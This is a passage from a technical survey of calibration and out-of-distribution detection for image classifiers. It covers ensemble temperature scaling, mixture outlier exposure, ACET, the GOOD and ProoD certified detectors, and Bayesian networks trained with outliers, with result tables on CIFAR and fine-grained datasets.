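The first term is the squared error, and the second is the squared error that a calibrated network with the same probabilities would have. The score is zero for a calibrated network, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar{p}$ of $M$ networks,

$$D(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i} D(p_i) - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr].$$

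The last sum is positive whenever two networks disagree, so averaging them pushes the score towards underconfidence, and the shift grows as the networks differ more. In the cat and dog example, three calibrated networks that each have a score of 0 form an ensemble with a score of −0.043.

Scaling each network separately therefore leaves the ensemble underconfident. Scaling the average instead means replacing each averaged probability $\bar{p}_k$ with

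$$\frac{\bar{p}_k^{\,1/T}}{\sum_j \bar{p}_j^{\,1/T}}.$$

In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the ensemble's average confidence from 86% to 95%, which equals its accuracy. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two orders on the full CIFAR-100 training set, without mixup:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Single network, scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
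| Ensemble, unscaled | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Ensemble of separately scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, scaled after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

The scaled single network has the lowest ECE, but the ensemble's higher accuracy gives it a much lower NLL. Scaling all the networks by one shared temperature, chosen so that their average fits best, worked about as well as scaling after averaging. The shared temperature made the individual networks slightly overconfident, which averaging corrected.

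Temperature scaling after averaging lowered ECE by much more in ensembles trained with mixup on small training sets. Rahaman and Thiery trained 30 networks with an alpha of 1 on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. The average ECE was 5.4% for a single network, 17.8% for the ensemble and 2.1% for the ensemble after scaling. With only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 50 of which were used to fit the temperature, scaling lowered the ensemble's ECE from 13.9% to 4.9%. The 4.9% figure had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across different choices of the 50 images, so with a validation set this small, the result depends a good deal on which images are chosen.

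After scaling, these ensembles still did better with mixup than without it. Wen and colleagues also found that temperature scaling improved the ECE of ensembles trained with confidence-adjusted mixup, but only on ordinary images.

The evidence on temperature scaling for shifted images is mixed. Rahaman and Thiery found that it lowered ECE on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 15.1% to 1.7%, while Wen and colleagues saw no further improvement on corrupted ones. The two results are compatible if Rahaman and Thiery's ensemble was still underconfident on the noisy images. A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so it can only worsen the calibration of an ensemble that a shift has already made overconfident.

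Rahaman and Thiery also report that scaling helps an ensemble recognise unfamiliar pictures, because it widened the gap in median entropy between familiar and unfamiliar pictures from 0.36 to 0.52. But changing the temperature can widen this gap without changing how the pictures rank, so a wider gap doesn't show that AUROC improved.

### Blending training pictures with outliers

Ordinary outlier exposure does little for a classifier of bird species that receives a species it has never seen. Random pictures from the web look so different from birds that the network can reject all of them without learning anything about the space between known species. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, fill some of that space by blending known pictures with outliers. For a labelled picture $x$ with one-hot label $y$, an outlier $x'$ and $K$ classes, the blend and its target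 are

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes, a blend of 70% cat and 30% circuit board has a target of 73% for cat and 3% for each other class. OpenMix makes the same blend but assigns the remaining 30% to an extra class for rejected inputs. Mixture outlier exposure instead trains the network to become steadily less confident as the picture moves from a known class to an outlier. A second version pastes a patch of one picture into the other, as CutMix does. Both versions add the loss on the mixed pictures to the ordinary loss on unmixed labelled pictures.

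Zhang and colleagues built four tests from collections of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. Each test had between 90 and 200 known classes and between 12 and 55 held-out classes. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer ResNet for ten epochs, using web pictures as outliers after removing 491,000 related to the four subjects. The table shows the share of pictures from held-out classes that the network rejected when the threshold was set to accept 95% of pictures from known classes, averaged over three choices of held-out classes.

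| Known classes | Clean data | Outlier exposure | Blended outliers | Pasted outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21% | 20% | 28% | 29% |
| Cars | 56% | 52% | 63% | 69% |
| Butterflies | 33% | 31% | 39% | 40% |
| Birds | 22% | 21% | 27% | 27% |

Outlier exposure did slightly worse than clean-data training in all four tests. Both kinds of mixed outlier helped on average, though the blended version did worse than clean-data training in one of the three aircraft splits. Even the best bird classifier accepted nearly three quarters of the pictures of new species.

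Ordinary outlier exposure remained a strong choice for pictures from the other three collections, such as cars shown to the bird classifier. The bird classifier rejected 98% of these pictures when trained this way, compared with 92% when trained with pasted outliers, 86% with blended outliers and 69% with clean data.

Mixing in outliers also improved accuracy by about one percentage point on average, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that blends close to a known class act as extra training images, which help because these datasets have few images per class.

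Simply adding the mixup loss to the outlier exposure loss lowered accuracy by up to 10% and could make the network worse than the clean-trained one at rejecting unfamiliar pictures, both those similar to the training pictures and those very different from them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to manifold intrusion, the collision problem described earlier for mixup. If a blend of two birds has internal features close to those of an outlier, the network has to give two species about 50% each for the blend but spread its probability over every species for the outlier.

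Blending known images with each other, without outliers, gave a smaller improvement on held-out classes. Ordinary mixup often makes networks worse at recognizing unfamiliar images. This version may have avoided that problem because it kept the standard loss on clean images, as RegMixup does.

### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

No finite collection of outliers can cover every input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the confidence of ReLU networks, a very common type, approaches 100% as inputs move away from the data in almost any direction. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

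1. As long as every ReLU stays either on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The on and off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat sides.
2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line. It can't return to a convex region that it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually stays in one of them.
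3. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed.
4. Unless two classes tie for the largest $v_k^\top x$, one logit pulls away from all the others at a constant rate, and its probability approaches 1.

Suppose the truck logit grows by 0.5 for each unit of $\alpha$, the nine other logits each grow by 0.3, and the constants are equal. The probability of truck is then 12% at an $\alpha$ of 1, 45% at 10, and 99.96% at 50. Temperature scaling only delays this increase, because a temperature of 2 doubles the $\alpha$ needed to reach the same confidence.

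The theorem requires that no two classes have identical $v_k$ in any region, which almost always holds in trained networks. A more important limit is that pixel brightness is bounded, so a real image cannot move indefinitely far from the training data. The theorem therefore applies most directly to inputs without a fixed range, such as some sensor readings, and doesn't show how a network responds to a photograph of a circuit board.

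### Training on worst-case noise

Hein and colleagues reduce the problem for images by training on noise. They make half of the noise pictures by shuffling the pixels of training pictures and half from random pixel values, then blur them and stretch their contrast. The simpler version of the method penalises high confidence on these pictures. The stronger version, ACET, combines this with the search used in adversarial training. For each noise picture $z$, it looks for a nearby picture $u$ on which the network is most confident, and penalises the confidence there:

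$$L = \text{CE}\bigl(p(x),y\bigr) + \lambda \max_{\|u-z\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_k \log p_k(u).$$

The perturbation limit $\epsilon$ is 0.3 of the full brightness range, far above the usual 8/255. Such a large change is acceptable because a heavily altered noise image still shows no cat or truck. Unlike ordinary adversarial training, ACET does not perturb in-distribution images. The table shows results for CIFAR-10.

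| | Clean data | Noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.4% |
| Average confidence, noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Average confidence, worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Average confidence, attacked CIFAR-10 pictures | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |
| AUROC, house numbers | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| AUROC, CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

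After training on ordinary noise, the network gave new noise pictures 10% confidence, but worst-case changes within the limit raised this to nearly 100%. Worst-case training prevented the increase without reducing accuracy. Neither kind of training helped with CIFAR-100 pictures, so noise can't replace outliers that look like photographs.

The theorem still holds after this training. Hein and colleagues had to multiply the pixel values of random noise by a median of 8 before the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, and by a median of 45 for the ACET network. For CIFAR-100, the median was 9.9 for both networks.

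### Guaranteed limits on confidence

A network that resists one attack may still fail against a better one. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore calculate an upper limit on the network's confidence anywhere near an outlier, and train the network to lower that limit. Their method, GOOD, calculates the lowest and highest values each unit can take. For example, if a unit computes $2a-b$, and both inputs are 0.5 but can each change by up to 0.01, its output must lie between 0.47 and 0.53. Repeating this through every layer gives a limit on the final confidence.

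This works very well when unfamiliar pictures are easy to tell from familiar ones. For a house-number classifier with 96.3% accuracy, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 pictures was guaranteed to stay above 97% for changes of up to 0.03 of the brightness range.

CIFAR-10 was harder, partly because the outliers still included pictures of its classes. Lowering the limit for every outlier also lowered confidence on familiar pictures and cut the ordinary AUROC against CIFAR-100 to 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for clean-data training. Applying the limit only to the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch raised it to 85.6%, with a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%.

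Bitterwolf and colleagues report that GOOD loses almost no accuracy, but they compare it with networks of the same restricted design. GOOD needs a fairly shallow network because the calculated limits become too loose in deep ones. Such a network reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with or without the guarantee, while an ordinary 18-layer ResNet reaches 95%.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoid this loss by using two networks. A small, shallow one estimates the probability $q(x)$ that a picture is familiar, with a guaranteed limit around outliers. An ordinary deep classifier gives class probabilities $r_k(x)$. The combined prediction of their system, ProoD, is

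$$p_k(x) = q(x)\,r_k(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

No class can have a probability above $1/K + (1-1/K)\,q(x)$, however confident the deep classifier is. With ten classes, if $q$ provably stays below 0.2 for every image close to a picture of a circuit board, the confidence on those images stays below 28%.

ProoD also prevents confidence from growing far from the data. The last layer of the small network gives a negative weight to every ReLU output it receives. Since these outputs are never negative, any that grow as the input moves away from the data push $q$ towards zero, and the probability of every class approaches $1/K$.

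Meinke and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10. They used pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar data and allowed changes of up to 0.01 of the brightness range. The attacks they tried give an upper limit on the worst-case AUROC, and the calculation gives a lower limit. ATOM, described earlier, trains on hard outliers.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, best attack found | AUROC, guaranteed |
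|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ACET with real outliers | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

ACET scored much higher in the earlier tests by Bitterwolf and colleagues, where its AUROC on house numbers under attack was 88.0%. The two studies used different outliers and attacks, but the large difference shows that a result against one set of attacks guarantees little about robustness to others.

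ProoD preserves accuracy, but its guarantee is weak. A guaranteed AUROC of 53% is close to chance, so an attacker who can alter every unfamiliar picture might still make the detector nearly useless. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUROC was 17% to 23% for three sets of natural pictures. None of the methods could guarantee a useful false-positive rate at 95% recall. ProoD's main practical benefits are therefore its accuracy, its detection of unaltered outliers and its low confidence far from the training data.

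### Outliers in Bayesian networks and deep ensembles

A Bayesian neural network uses a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. In principle, these networks should disagree about unfamiliar pictures, which would lower the average confidence. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that this often fails in practice, and argue that Bayesian networks lag behind outlier exposure mainly because they train without outliers. They tested four ways of adding them:

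- An extra class for all outliers.
- Soft labels for every picture, uniform for outliers, with a loss based on the Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty over probabilities.
- One-hot labels and ordinary cross-entropy for familiar pictures, with the Dirichlet loss only for outliers.
- The usual outlier exposure loss, which they justify by listing each outlier once under every class.

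The Dirichlet loss takes the logarithm of each label entry, which is undefined for the zeros in a one-hot label. This probably explains why using this loss for every picture lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. Adding an extra class was the simplest option and generally worked best for recognising unfamiliar pictures.

The table compares several methods under the same protocol, with shrunken ImageNet pictures as outliers. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the network accepts, averaged over six test sets. The Laplace approximation is a simple Bayesian method that places a normal distribution around the weights of a trained network.

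| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ECE | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 52.4% | 10.0% | 81.0% | 14.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 22.8% | 13.2% | 54.0% | 15.0% |
| Laplace | 53.6% | 7.5% | 81.3% | 8.3% |
| Laplace, extra class | 20.1% | 6.6% | 47.4% | 6.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 32.3% | 4.5% | 73.3% | 1.9% |
| Deep ensemble, extra class | 17.0% | 4.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

The deep ensemble with an extra class accepted the fewest unfamiliar pictures on both datasets. Adding the outliers barely changed its ECE, whereas mixup increases ECE much more. This is probably because outlier training lowers confidence mainly on unfamiliar pictures, while mixup lowers it on familiar ones. But some kinds of averaging don't keep ECE stable when outliers are added. With a more elaborate Bayesian method that samples many sets of weights, the extra class raised ECE on CIFAR-10 from 1.7% to 6.2%.

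The ECE figures should also be treated with some caution. The handwritten-digit network trained on clean data has 99.4% accuracy but an ECE of 6.4%. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.6 points of that, so the network would have to be strongly underconfident, which is unusual after training on clean data. The differences in FPR95 are stronger evidence than those in calibration.

Averaging the predictions of several networks did not always help when they were trained without outliers. When Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks to judge the sentiment of film reviews, both a single network and a deep ensemble accepted every unfamiliar text at the 95% threshold, while outlier exposure and the Laplace approximation with an extra class accepted none.

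They also tried blurred noise as the only outliers. On CIFAR-10, this gave an FPR95 of 31.0% for ordinary outlier exposure and 26.4% for the Laplace approximation with an extra class. Both results were worse than with ImageNet outliers, but much better than the 52.4% for training on clean data. But some of the test sets were also synthetic noise, so these averages probably overstate how much training on noise helps with photographs.

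On corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, training with outliers generally improved the calibration of the Bayesian networks, but the extra class did worse than the other three options. Corruption makes a cat picture look more like an outlier, so the network moves probability from "cat" to the extra class. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest measuring calibration only on pictures with a low probability for the extra class. This leaves out recognisable cats that the deployed system would reject, so a developer also needs to count those.
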